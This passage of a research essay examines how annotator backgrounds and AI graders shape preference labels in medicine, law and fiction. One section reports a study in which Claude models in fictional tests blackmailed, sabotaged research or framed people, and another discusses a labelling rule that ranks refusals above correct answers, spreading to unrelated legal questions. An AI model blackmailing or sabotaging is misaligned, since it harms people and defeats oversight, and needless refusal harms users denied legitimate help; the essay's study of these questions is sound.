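The study can't identify the cause either, because the researchers did not vary the annotators. In medicine, Llama 3 and Qwen3 tended to favour the same groups (a correlation of 0.68), but in law their biases tended to run in opposite directions (−0.52). The legal result counts against the simplest explanation, that both models absorbed the same prejudices from the web. Something particular to each model's training may be responsible, which could be the people who labelled its legal answers or the mix of legal texts in its pretraining.

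## In creative writing, whose taste do the labels carry, and what does this mean for writers outside the mainstream?

A wrong dose or a misquoted statute makes an answer worse for any reader. Creative writing has few errors of that kind, so when an annotator compares two drafts of a story's opening paragraph, such as one about a man clearing out his dead father's house, the choice mostly reflects the annotator's taste. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues shows how much that taste varies, using one group of 28 readers with graduate training in writing and another of 516 college-educated members of the public.

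Readers compared human and AI imitations of the same author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, without knowing which was which. The passages were up to 450 words long. In one task readers chose the better-written passage, and in another they chose the one closer to the author's style. They made 10,920 judgments in total.

At first, the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded) worked only from a prompt that included 20 samples of the author's work. On writing quality, trained readers tended to favor the human text (the odds ratio for the AI text was 0.13), while general readers leaned toward the AI text (1.82).

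### What the odds ratios mean

The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. If readers choose the AI passage 75% of the time, its odds are 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and a value of 1 means no preference. Here it divides the AI passage's odds by the human passage's odds. With only two passages to choose from, the second figure is the first one turned upside down, so the ratio is the square of the AI passage's odds:

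odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

where p is the probability that a reader chooses the AI passage. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means odds of 0.36, so trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. Anyone who mistook 0.13 for the odds themselves would get 12%, a much more lopsided result. The table converts all eight ratios in this way. For the fine-tuned models, the percentages match the probabilities that the researchers published.

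| AI text and question | Trained readers: odds ratio (chose AI) | General readers: odds ratio (chose AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Trained readers also agreed with one another more about the quality of the prompted passages, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 for general readers. Combined with the percentages above, these figures imply that two trained readers picked the same passage about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%, only slightly above the 50% expected from random picks.

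Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to disagree, because their tastes are diverse. Some readers may also have had no real preference and picked a passage because the task required it. Their slight lean towards AI text is still real, since 19 of them judged each prompted pair and thousands of judgments are enough to reveal a small difference. But we can infer very little from it about what any one reader likes.

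### Why the trained readers changed sides

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt, and trained each model to turn the descriptions back into its author's prose. Both pools of readers now preferred the AI text. On the Bradley-Terry scale, trained readers moved from 1.02 points against it on quality to 0.31 points in its favour, and general readers moved from 0.30 to 0.85 points in its favour.

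This is strong evidence against a fixed expert taste for human writing, because trained readers who objected to machine prose as such should have rejected the fine-tuned passages too. They seem to have reacted to particular features of the prompted models' prose. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among trained readers, the density of clichés explained about 16% of the link between a high detection score and a low preference. All three measured stylistic features together explained about 25%, so most of the link remains unexplained.

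A developer who had collected only the first set of labels could easily have misread them, because they could reflect a preference for human authors, a dislike of clichés, or a dislike of something else the prompted models did in 2024. A reward model that learned to penalise that year's clichés might be of little use once models stopped using them.

The fine-tuning result also has limits. It covers 30 authors instead of 50 and only one of the three models. The human passages were short exercises in imitation, so readers did not compare the AI text with these writers' work in their own voices or at novel length. The gap between the pools on quality shrank from 1.3 points to 0.5, but general readers still liked the AI text more than the other pool did.

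### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined how readers justified their choices, using the same 28 trained readers and an earlier group of 131 members of the public. Experts preferred the human text in 83% of the prompted pairs, but this figure counts majority votes, which exaggerate a shared preference. After fine-tuning, the two groups' preferences did not differ significantly. The larger study did find a difference, probably because thousands of individual judgments can reveal a gap that 90 majority votes cannot.

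General readers mostly praised writing that flowed, was well organised and was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so the reader marked the passage down for a feature the task required.

Trained readers wrote more than general readers (126 words on average, against 79) and said more about the narrator's voice, the characters' motives and what an image contributes. Two trained readers faulted the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. In another pair, a trained reader admired a narrator who sounded like someone who spends his life online, while a general reader found the same passage too conversational and had to reread it.

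These explanations may exaggerate the difference in taste. All the trained readers had taught writing, so they had practice finding reasons for a judgment. One of them admitted afterwards that she had looked mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Trained readers can apparently reward fluency too, even if they describe their standards differently.

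### Modelling a reader from the text

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to infer what readers value from their ratings alone. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varies. They treat a reader's opinion of a story as a weighted sum:

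U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Here x₁ to x₁₇ are the story's features and w₁ to w₁₇ show how much this reader cares about each. The gating network that weighted 19 objectives works the same way, except that its weights depend on the prompt instead of the reader.

A random forest, which combines many small decision trees and can capture interactions between features, predicted choices better than a simple sum. Marco and colleagues trained one forest per reader to predict, from the difference in features between two stories, which story that reader had rated higher. They then extracted the importance of each feature for each reader and sorted readers with similar profiles into two groups.

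The first group, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, while the second, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to range of themes, rhetorical variety and changes of feeling. The stories these experts liked were less uniformly cheerful, and their neighbouring sentences were less closely connected in meaning.

The two profiles fit the reasons that readers gave Chakrabarty and Dhillon, but the effect of the readers can't be separated from the effect of the stories, because each dataset had its own readers and its own texts. Sixty-eight business students, two-thirds of all the readers, judged film synopses by ordinary people and a small language model, and preferred the AI text 58% of the time. Seven experts compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker* and preferred the AI text 2% of the time. The human writing was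 much stronger in the experts' comparison, so expertise can't explain the whole gap.

The same problem affects the weights, because a feature can predict someone's choices only if it varies among the stories that person read. Two collections of stories could therefore produce two profiles even if every reader had the same taste. But when ten literature students judged stories written from a single prompt, some fell into each group, which suggests that readers matter as well.

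### What a reward model would learn from each pool

Suppose a language model can write in two styles, one like the prompted AI passages and one like the trained writers' passages, and starts out using each half the time. A reward model that learned from the trained readers would score the AI style 1.02 points lower than the writers' style. With β = 5, the language model would then use the AI style less than 1% of the time. A reward model that learned from the general readers would score the AI style 0.30 points higher, and the language model would use it 82% of the time.

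If a developer combined the pools and weighted every judgment equally, the AI style would win 53% of comparisons, and a language model trained on them would use that style about 65% of the time. Trained readers had the stronger and more consistent preference, but they made only 450 of the 3,300 quality judgments on prompted passages, too few to outweigh the rest.

For the story about the dead father, the general readers would probably choose the clear and orderly paragraph. The trained readers might choose the one that doesn't mention the death, if its broken sentences seemed to serve the story. These are predictions, since nobody has trained a language model on these two sets of choices and checked what it writes.

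There is some evidence that preference training can pick up even one person's manner. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who compared pairs of sentences and explained their decisions. In one dataset, a classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single annotation and 96% of the time from 50 averaged together. The researchers then trained small language models to prefer one annotator's explanations to the others', and the models' explanations became more recognisably that person's. The training required knowing who had written each explanation, and the explanations were very different from fiction.

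### Training is only one difference between readers

The two pools of readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study differed mainly in expertise, but also in background and pay. The trained readers all lived in the United States and were 25 to 35 years old, while the general readers were born in the United States or Britain. The trained readers earned at least $75 for ten comparisons, and the general readers about $15 an hour. The trained group included 16 women, 11 men and one non-binary person, from several ethnic backgrounds. However, neither of the two studies compared readers by gender or ethnicity, and a group of 28 could reveal only very large differences.

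The trained readers also rated passages by writers from the same kind of programme as their own, who had probably absorbed similar advice about what to cut and what to leave unsaid. Their preference for human text may have been partly a preference for the style taught in those programmes. Including passages by accomplished writers with no such training would have helped to separate the two preferences.

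Expert annotators can bring the tastes of the culture that trained them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who argues that the slogans of American writing programmes, such as "Show, don't tell" and "Find your voice", reflect changing beliefs about identity, class and gender. A developer who hires graduates of these programmes gets skilled annotators, but also gets one country's recent idea of good prose.

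Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing the effect of where annotators live. Companies often recruit annotators in the Global South, and some commentators have suggested that these workers' English explains why chatbots overuse words such as "delve". Juzek and Ward identified words that Meta's Llama used much more often after training on human preferences. They then asked 400 people, nine in ten of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between scientific summaries with many or few of these words. They excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants chose the summaries with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

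That result is weaker than it looks. The main test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between summaries, but it tests whether the 52.4% differs from zero, when it should test whether it differs from 50%. The estimate is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, so chance could easily explain the difference. The experiment also had no participants from richer countries for comparison. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, dialect or the habit of skimming unfamiliar text would explain such a preference.

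### How a liking for the familiar narrows style

Annotators may share one preference whatever their background, which is a liking for text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and tested whether the more predictable answer, according to a pretrained model, received a higher score for helpfulness. It did, with either of two pretrained models as the measure. They describe the score as

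score = true value + α × log(old probability)

where the old probability is how likely the model was to write the answer before this training, and α is the strength of the raters' liking for the typical. Putting this score into the earlier formula for reinforcement learning gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × true value)

If two openings are equally good, the last term is the same for both, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Suppose αβ is 1 and the model originally wrote an orderly opening 80% of the time and a fragmented one 20%. Training squares both probabilities, which become 94% and 6% after rescaling. The fragmented opening becomes much rarer, even though no annotator thought it worse on its merits.

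Creative writing is especially vulnerable to this effect because many different drafts can be equally good. The effect also disadvantages people who write in a dialect or form that is rare in the pretraining text, since their style starts with a low probability and the exponent lowers it further. But the evidence for α comes from general questions and answers, not fiction. Predictable answers may also be clearer, so raters who prefer them may be rewarding clarity as well as familiarity. *Verbalized Sampling* did not compare groups of raters, so it can't show which group's sense of what is familiar a model learns.

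AI-written stories are repetitive. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories and found that 88% of them contained at least one of the same 11 words. Half the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and the name "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in recent published novels.

The training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models, is public, so the researchers searched it for the source. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3% of the stories that the model learned to imitate, 8% of the stories in its preference data and 11% of those used in reinforcement learning. This suggests that the habit comes from the later stages of training, but the words are still far rarer in that data than in the model's own stories. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers the model away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many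 of the other stories, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice.

Nobody can yet attribute the lighthouses to annotators' taste. In the preference data, Hamilton and Mimno counted mentions only in the story that won each comparison. If the losing stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the choices gave the model no reason to favor lighthouses. They also did not establish who or what made the choices.

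Other stages of training can narrow style too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a finding that much of the variety disappears when models learn to imitate example answers, before they are trained on any comparisons. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) lists training on AI-written text among the proposed causes of narrowing. But narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output is more varied than the text it is meant to match, and that training on examples can correct either too little or too much variety.

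### Indian writers and AI suggestions

A narrow range of styles affects people more if their own style lies outside it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email their boss asking for leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

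The model's first suggestion for a favourite festival was always Christmas, and for food it was always pizza or sushi. Most writers ignored these suggestions, but the suggestions still affected how they described their own choices. One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while another who used it called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

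With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. The emails are more informative, because a request for leave rarely mentions national dishes or festivals. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country 83% of the time without AI and only 60% with it.

Some of this convergence is to be expected, since both groups were accepting text from the same model. To find out which group's style had changed more, the researchers compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. Indians' writing moved towards Americans' unassisted style (effect size 0.22) more than Americans' writing moved towards Indians' (0.12), though both effects are small. Indians also took more of their text from the AI (53%, compared with 42% for Americans), which may account for part of the difference.

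The experiment shows that one model's suggestions changed people's writing, but not whether labels caused the effect. GPT-4o could have learned to suggest Christmas from its pretraining text, from example answers or from annotators' choices, and the researchers varied none of these. The tasks were also short and practical, and people may try harder to keep their own voice when writing a story.

### Black writers and the problem of imitation

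For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use AI writing tools. Each participant wrote a message passing on gossip to a close friend, in whatever language came naturally. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to continue the message in the same voice.

Participants valued the tools for making their work sound more professional. They also described software that "corrected" their slang into nonsense, and one said autocorrect "wasn't built for us". This complaint probably has little to do with preference labels, because autocorrect can fail by not recognising a word.

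One participant gave ChatGPT's imitation an "A for effort". Another said that hers seemed to draw on films from the 1970s, and felt that the model was making assumptions about her. Some wanted AI to write in African American English, while others felt that the language belonged to their community and that AI should not use it.

The study had only 13 participants, nearly all under 35, so it can't show how common each view is. But it shows why adding Black annotators to a pool would not produce one agreed answer. If half of them rewarded a reply in dialect and half rejected it, a reward model would score the two styles about equally, which would satisfy neither half. If both imitations in a pair are bad, the label records only which one is less bad. Accuracy tests also suggest that reward models handle the dialect poorly, so even a good draft may score too low.

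Reclaimed words, former insults that a group now uses for itself, raise a different problem. Basoah and colleagues cite research in which software for detecting toxic language flagged African American English more often than equivalent phrases in standard English. An annotator who doesn't know how a community uses a word could similarly mark down a realistic character as offensive because of a line of dialogue. That label would reflect a gap in knowledge more than a difference in taste, so annotators from the community could correct it more easily than they could settle whether AI should use their dialect at all. None of the studies above tests this.

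These studies don't test unfamiliar story forms either. The Japanese form *kishōtenketsu*, for example, has four parts and depends on an unexpected turn in the third, often without a central conflict. General readers who want a story to be easy to follow might find the turn confusing, and readers from American writing programmes might ask what the character wants. Chakrabarty and colleagues did include authors from Japan and South Korea, but their readers judged English passages too short to show the structure of a whole story. To learn whether a pool of annotators would penalise the form, researchers would have to show complete stories to readers who know it and readers who don't.

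## Does the annotator pool still matter when AI models do the labelling?

Developers now get many of their labels from AI models, so worries about annotator pools may be out of date. If one AI grader compares answers about ibuprofen, leases and short stories using the same written instructions, domain and annotator pool are no longer confounded. A developer who finds the labels too cautious can edit the instructions and run the grader again, which is much quicker than hiring new doctors. On this view, a model's priorities come from a written policy that people can read and correct, and the backgrounds of a few hundred contractors hardly matter.

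People still influence the labels when an AI model assigns them, because people write the instructions and the grader is a language model that learned from earlier annotators. The argument that the annotator pool no longer matters is strong only for the labelling step.

### Where people still make the choices

AI models can supply training labels by comparing two answers and choosing the better one, as a contractor would. They can also check answers against a rubric that people wrote, as GPT-4.1 did when researchers trained models on HealthBench. Or a developer can write principles and have an AI turn them into training text, so that nobody has to compare answers.

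| Method | What people decide | What the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI compares answers | The prompts, the grading instructions and some of the labels that trained the grader | Which answer wins |
| AI applies a human-written rubric | The criteria and their points | Whether an answer meets each criterion |
| Training on written principles | The principles and the method for turning them into examples | How the principles apply to each case |

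The rubric gives people the most direct control. An AI grader may misread a criterion, but it can't change how many points that criterion is worth. An instruction to "choose the more helpful answer" gives people much less control, because the grader has to rely on whatever it has learned about helpfulness.

Human rubric writers are hard to replace with models. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write a short rubric for each legal question before comparing two answers to it. For four of the models, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. For the fifth, Kimi-K2.5, it fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. The researchers suspect that the models' rubrics were too generic, rewarding clarity and completeness, while legal annotators name the particular issues an answer has to address.

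### Legal preferences labelled by AI

In 2026, two research teams each published a legal dataset called LegalRewardBench that relies heavily on AI labels. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered each question using ten passages from a legal manual. In half the cases, the researchers had removed the passage that contained the answer.

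GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then labelled whether each response attempted an answer and, if so, whether the passages supported that answer and whether it was correct and complete. A fixed rule turned these labels into 1,220 preference pairs.

That rule ranks an attempt above a refusal when the passages contain the answer, and a refusal above any attempt, even a correct one, when they don't. The researchers chose this priority between caution and directness, and GPT-OSS-120B only supplied the facts to which the rule applied. When the passages lack the answer, an adviser at a free legal clinic might still prefer a partial answer with a clear warning, but the rule would probably treat that as an attempt and rank it below a refusal.

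To test how much the labels depended on GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers had three other AI models label the same responses, then rebuilt the pairs. The preference stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2% (15 pairs). The rest presumably became ties.

Most of these judgments were easy, however. In 957 of the pairs, one model answered and the other refused, and 99.8% of those preferences stayed the same. The other 263 pairs depended on the quality of the answers, and the published figures imply that only about 62% of those preferences stayed the same and about 5% reversed. The AI graders agreed least about whether the passages supported an answer, with a kappa of 0.379. A developer who saw only the 1.2% figure could easily overestimate how well AI graders agree on difficult legal questions.

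For their Chinese dataset, Huang and colleagues had legal annotators write the rubrics and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the answers to most tasks. Five master's students in law then checked the resulting pairs, and the researchers kept a pair only if the student agreed with the automatic label. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also discards the cases that could show where lawyers' judgments differ from those of AI graders.

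In a further check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with the automatic labels about as often. This supports the case for using AI in place of human annotators. But everyone worked from the same rubrics, which left the students little room to apply their own priorities.

The same team used GPT-5.2 to label a separate training set of about 39,000 pairs. For each question, GPT-5.2 scored six answers against a reference answer, and the best and worst became a pair. The 1.2% reversal rate doesn't apply to these labels because a different grader produced them using a different method.

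Training reward models on the 39,000 pairs helped little. Without this training, the language model Qwen3-8B picked the better answer in 75.7% of the human-checked pairs. Training raised that to 79.0% with one design and lowered it to about 73% with another. Showing the model a reference answer instead of training it raised its accuracy to 82.3%, but this comparison favours reference answers because the benchmark's rubrics were based on them.

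### Why AI graders can agree with one another but not with people

AI graders may agree because their grades accurately reflect what people want, or because they were trained on similar text and have similar habits. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among their graders does not replace checks by lawyers.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether making AI graders more consistent also brings their scores closer to people's. Five graders scored news summaries using a rubric. An AI editor then rewrote the criteria they disagreed on most, without seeing any human labels. Agreement among the graders rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their rank correlation with expert ratings went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change chance could easily explain.

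As a control, the editor rewrote the same number of other criteria. This barely affected agreement among the graders, so the gain came from clarifying the disputed criteria, not from editing in general. The graders' correlation with the experts was slightly higher in the control, at 0.516, though that difference could also be chance.

Suppose a medical rubric rewards "appropriate caution", which some graders take to mean listing warning signs and others recommending a doctor. If the rubric's editor chooses the second meaning, the graders will agree more. But the editor can't tell from their disagreement which meaning the doctors intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then deciding what they should mean from some human labels or the original instructions.

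The researchers also tried this on part of HealthBench and found no clear improvement in either kind of agreement. The editor changed only 5 of 34 types of criteria there, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Alpha among the five graders was just 0.375 with the original criteria. A medical model trained with one of these graders could therefore learn something different from one trained with another, even if both used the same doctors' rubrics.

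### Whose judgments do AI graders match?

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open language models with 971 human annotators, who had rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments, all on five-point scales. The emails and Reddit comments came from the POPQUORN dataset.

The researchers compared the full spread of ratings instead of the averages. For one comment about abortion laws, four men gave ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5. The researchers' measure is

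similarity = 1 − D / 4

where D is the average number of steps by which one group's ratings would have to move to match the other's. Here D is 1, so the similarity is 0.75. A score of 1 would mean identical spreads.

When the models had no information about the annotator, they matched White and college-educated people best. The gap in similarity between White and Black annotators averaged 0.089 for base models, which had only been pretrained, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which had further training to follow requests. The smaller gap means the models' ratings would have to move about a fifth of a step further to match Black annotators than to match White annotators. Men and women differed by less than 0.01.

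For age, however, base models generally matched the oldest annotators best, while most instruction-tuned models matched the youngest. Training after pretraining therefore seems to change whose judgments a grader reproduces, although the study doesn't establish whether annotators or something else in that training caused the change.

Telling the grader to answer as, say, a Black woman would may not correct the imbalance. Occhipinti and colleagues found that such instructions brought base models closer to every group. For instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero, because similarity rose for White and male annotators but fell for Black, Asian and female ones. The falls were mainly on offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.035 for both Asian annotators and women. On politeness, similarity did not fall for any minority group. Education did not follow the pattern,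 since similarity rose for people with only a high-school education and fell for those with graduate degrees.

The instruction-tuned models seem to have exaggerated differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the models raised their ratings by 0.080 when told to answer as a Black person. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet the models raised theirs by 0.039 when told to answer as a woman.

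The models initially rated emails as much less polite than people did, so raising their ratings usually brought them closer to people's. This was true even for Asian annotators, who rated emails as slightly less polite than average. A model's ratings can therefore move closer to a group's without the model having learned anything about that group's views.

Maurer and colleagues' analysis of POPQUORN showed that the 251 annotators who rated offensiveness were too few to establish group differences of about this size. The evidence that a demographic label changes the models' ratings is stronger than the evidence about how far each group's true opinion differs from the average.

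The study didn't cover medical advice, legal advice or fiction, but it still gives developers good reason not to replace Black patients as annotators with an AI model told to answer like a Black patient.

### Training from written principles

The best evidence that training a model on principles can achieve what training it on labels can't comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional situations where the models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained a model on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma.

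Claude made these examples by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of tests with the rewriting step and 19% without it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

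The researchers also tried selecting good training examples with the preference model they used in reinforcement learning, which models people's preferences. This worked worse than using an AI judge with explicit instructions. They think the preference model was a poor guide to good behaviour in such unusual situations. Written principles can therefore help where annotators' past choices offer little guidance.

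But Kutasov and colleagues tested behaviour that almost any annotator would condemn, such as blackmail. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when doctors and patients disagree about how strongly to recommend a clinic visit. A principle such as "be helpful but careful" would leave that decision to the model, which would probably rely on its earlier training. The backgrounds of the people who write the principles could also matter as much as those of people who write rubrics, but the study did not compare principles written by different people.

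Principles may also change a model's behaviour less than intended. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) said that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that applies to caution and directness, a model could learn a general principle and still keep the habits it picked up from doctors' labels in medicine and lawyers' labels in law.

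### Does AI labelling remove a pool's values?

AI labelling can remove a pool's values if people deliberately replace them, for example by writing a new rule for when a legal assistant should refuse. Otherwise, it is more likely to hide those values. Suppose an AI grader learned from pools A and B to prefer cautious answers in medicine and direct answers in law. If that grader labelled a new dataset, the documentation would list it as the only annotator for both domains, and readers would not learn that two pools had shaped the labels.

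The grader could also strengthen the original preference. Pool A chose the cautious answer 73% of the time, a lead of one point on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the grader chooses it 95% of the time, a reward model trained on the grader's labels will learn a lead of 2.9 points. With β = 1 and equal starting odds, the final language model will give the cautious answer 95% of the time instead of 73%, and the direct answer's share will fall from 27% to 5%.

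No study here has followed a pool's preference through an AI grader in this way, but Occhipinti and colleagues found that instruction-tuned graders usually put most of their probability on one or two of the five possible ratings, while base models spread theirs more evenly. Developers could preserve more of the disagreement by training on the grader's probabilities instead of only its top choice, provided those probabilities reflected how people disagree.

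An AI grader can also spread one group's priorities to domains the group never labelled. Franzone and colleagues trained a model on general preference pairs and their Victorian criminal-law pairs, then tested it on questions about American housing law. Its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%, mainly because it stopped answering "yes" to almost everything. That change was useful, but a preference for refusing could also carry over and affect tenants whose problems the people who wrote the refusal rule had never considered.

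## Who should label each kind of task, and how should disagreement be handled?

Someone has to choose the rule for when to recommend a doctor, even if an AI grader applies it. Doctors have a claim to choose it because they know the medicine, patients because they live with the consequences, and developers because they are responsible for the product. Who should choose depends on what the labels are for.

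*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under *extension*, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, so the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. Under *evidence*, they help the designers learn a fact, such as a safe dose, or a community's opinion, such as whether a word is offensive. Under *authority*, they decide on behalf of a wider population, and the designers have reason to comply even if they would have chosen differently. The table applies these roles to the headache example.

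| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer better fits our guidelines? | Mostly as error |
| Evidence of facts | People with relevant expertise | Is this dose limit correct? | Take the majority view |
| Evidence of preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most patients find this too cautious? | Record the share on each side |
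| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant urge a doctor's visit here? | Use a rule people can accept as fair, such as majority rule |

On this account, doctors and lawyers are the right people to check a dose or a court deadline, but their training gives them no special right to decide how much risk a patient or tenant should accept. Trained writers can give evidence about craft, such as whether a passage resembles a particular author's style. A representative sample suits questions about what the public wants or questions the public should decide. But the people most affected by a priority, such as uninsured patients, may be a small minority of the sample.

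Developers sometimes mix these roles without noticing. Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But they also asked contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". That wording doesn't specify whose idea of harm to apply, so some contractors may have followed company policy and others their own conscience.

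A developer can't treat annotators both as an extension of its staff and as an authority on the model's priorities. If it recruits a representative sample and then drops the members who disagree with its staff, the remaining annotators represent the staff. If it still announced that the public had chosen the model's priorities, it would be shifting responsibility onto people who had little power, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

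### The case for experts and the case for users

The best argument for using experts as labellers is that people can't penalise errors they don't notice. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, seven doctors assessed AI answers about diabetes. ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, scored well for its clear, step-by-step instructions, but its facts were poor where safety was at stake. A patient might have noticed the clear instructions but not the errors. Similarly, a layperson would struggle to notice that ChatGPT had explained the wrong traffic offence.

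But users know things that experts don't, such as whether they can afford to follow the advice. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular situation are often best placed to see how a decision will harm them. Users are also the people harmed by a bad priority, which is a reason to give them a say even when they know nothing the experts don't.

Both arguments are right about different parts of the same answer. Suppose an assistant tells the woman with the four-day headache to stay within the dose limit on the packet, to get urgent help if the pain becomes sudden and severe, and otherwise to see a doctor this week. The dose limit and the warning sign are matters of fact, and doctors should check them. "See a doctor this week" is partly a value judgment. Suppose one in 1,000 people with such a headache (an invented figure) has a serious illness that a visit this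 week would catch. Doctors are the right people to estimate that number, but they can't tell from medical training alone whether one early diagnosis is worth 999 unnecessary visits. A visit might take an insured office worker an afternoon, but it might cost an uninsured cleaner a week's wages.

Some researchers already divide the work this way. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated AI answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The doctors judged accuracy, completeness and potential harm, among other things, while the laypeople judged whether the answers were easy to understand, trustworthy and possible to act on. But only the doctors judged whether an answer conveyed the right degree of urgency, which is a value judgment. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts rated accuracy, precision and style, and patients rated trust, comprehension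 and emotional tone. Neither study had both groups rate the same quality, so neither shows how much the groups would disagree about it.

The same split works in law. A lawyer should check whether a tenant must give written notice before withholding rent, and tenants should have more say over whether the answer opens with the law or with what to do this month. Experts have much less to check in fiction. Coyne leaves decisions about a model's style mainly to its developer, whose product and reputation are at stake. That is reasonable for the assistant's own tone, but much less so when a writer asks it to write the opening of her story.

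Coyne recommends a separate labelling process for each quality, but accepts that this needs more computing power and doesn't settle how much each quality should count. In medicine, a sensible rule would be for doctors to reject wrong or dangerous answers and for patients to then rank the rest, so that a reassuring tone could not make up for a wrong dose.

### Finding out who disagrees, and whether they mean it

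If each pool of annotators labels some prompts from every domain, developers can separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the task. The experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggests that even a small overlap helps. But a lawyer may have no basis for choosing between two medical answers. Doctors could first check that both answers are accurate, so that the lawyer would only have to judge qualities such as caution and tone.

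Developers also need to link each label to a few facts about the annotator's background. A short questionnaire is enough to collect these, so cost is less of a concern than the risk to privacy.

Whether to keep disagreement or settle it by vote depends on the question. A majority vote among doctors is a reasonable way to settle a dose limit, but a vote on how strongly to recommend a visit would hide that 40% of patients wanted something else. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every one, but it would also hide that disagreement.

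Some disagreement, however, is only noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Keeping every label would also keep this noise. They suggest showing annotators a few items twice, which is cheap and gives some idea of how much disagreement would remain if people rated the items again.

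Ordinary users are a cheaper source of labels than hired annotators, but nobody has vetted these users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the stronger one. This could work for factual questions. In fiction, deciding which model is stronger already depends on somebody's taste, so the method could give the least weight to the readers whose taste the developer most needs to learn about.

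### Predicting a range of scores

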